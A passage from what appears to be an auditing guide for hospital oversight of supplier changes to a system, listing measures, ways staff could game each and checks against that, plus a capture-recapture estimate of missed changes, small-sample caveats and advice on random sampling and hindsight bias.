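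| Share of changes found only by monitoring | If it is high, suppliers' notices are not arriving or nobody reads them | Loosen the alarm limits so that monitoring finds less | Make a few harmless test changes and see whether monitoring finds them |
| Temporary changes past their expiry date | Nobody is responsible for ending them | Renew them, or relabel them as permanent | Count the days from the first approval, and ask for the full review behind any that became permanent |
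| Emergency changes as a share of all changes | If it rises, staff may be using emergencies to skip the queue | Record them as routine and backdate the form | Compare the date on the form with the system's own logs |
| Share of reviews that altered the change | If it is near zero, reviewers may be approving everything | Make trivial edits, or leave out an obvious safeguard for the reviewer to add | Read a sample and ask what harm each alteration could have prevented |
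| Harm found after a change | Reviews or tests are missing hazards | Stop looking early, or blame something else | Fix the follow-up date in advance, and let someone outside the team decide the cause |

For the fourth measure, the hospital should count changes to its own arrangements, such as a new threshold, an extra test or a decision to stop using the system, because it can rarely alter the supplier's change.

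The first measure can also help to estimate how many changes nobody found. Suppose that in one year notices revealed 40 changes, monitoring revealed 30, and 20 were on both lists. The hospital knows of 50 changes, 10 of which it found only by monitoring. Monitoring caught half of the changes that notices revealed (20 of 40). If it also caught half of all changes, there were about

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

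in total, and the hospital missed about ten. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It assumes that the two lists are independent. In practice, large changes are more likely to be on both, so the true number missed is probably higher than ten. The people who run the monitoring should also record what they find before they see the notices.

Some of these measures are unreliable when the numbers are small. If 19% of full reviews normally lead to an alteration, a hospital that does 14 a year will still have a year without one about one time in twenty. An auditor who finds such a year should read the files before concluding that the reviews are rubber-stamping.

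An auditor can also take a random sample of all changes, which avoids the main weakness of accident records, that they leave out changes that went well. For example, the auditor could randomly pick 30 changes that staff had classed as in kind and ask someone else to classify them again. If all 30 were correct, the error rate is probably below about 10%. If six were wrong, the number of full reviews is low partly because staff misclassified changes that needed one.

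Assessors should judge the quality of these reviews before learning what happened next. Otherwise, a careless review will look adequate if a year without incidents followed, and a careful one will look negligent if it missed an obscure fault.
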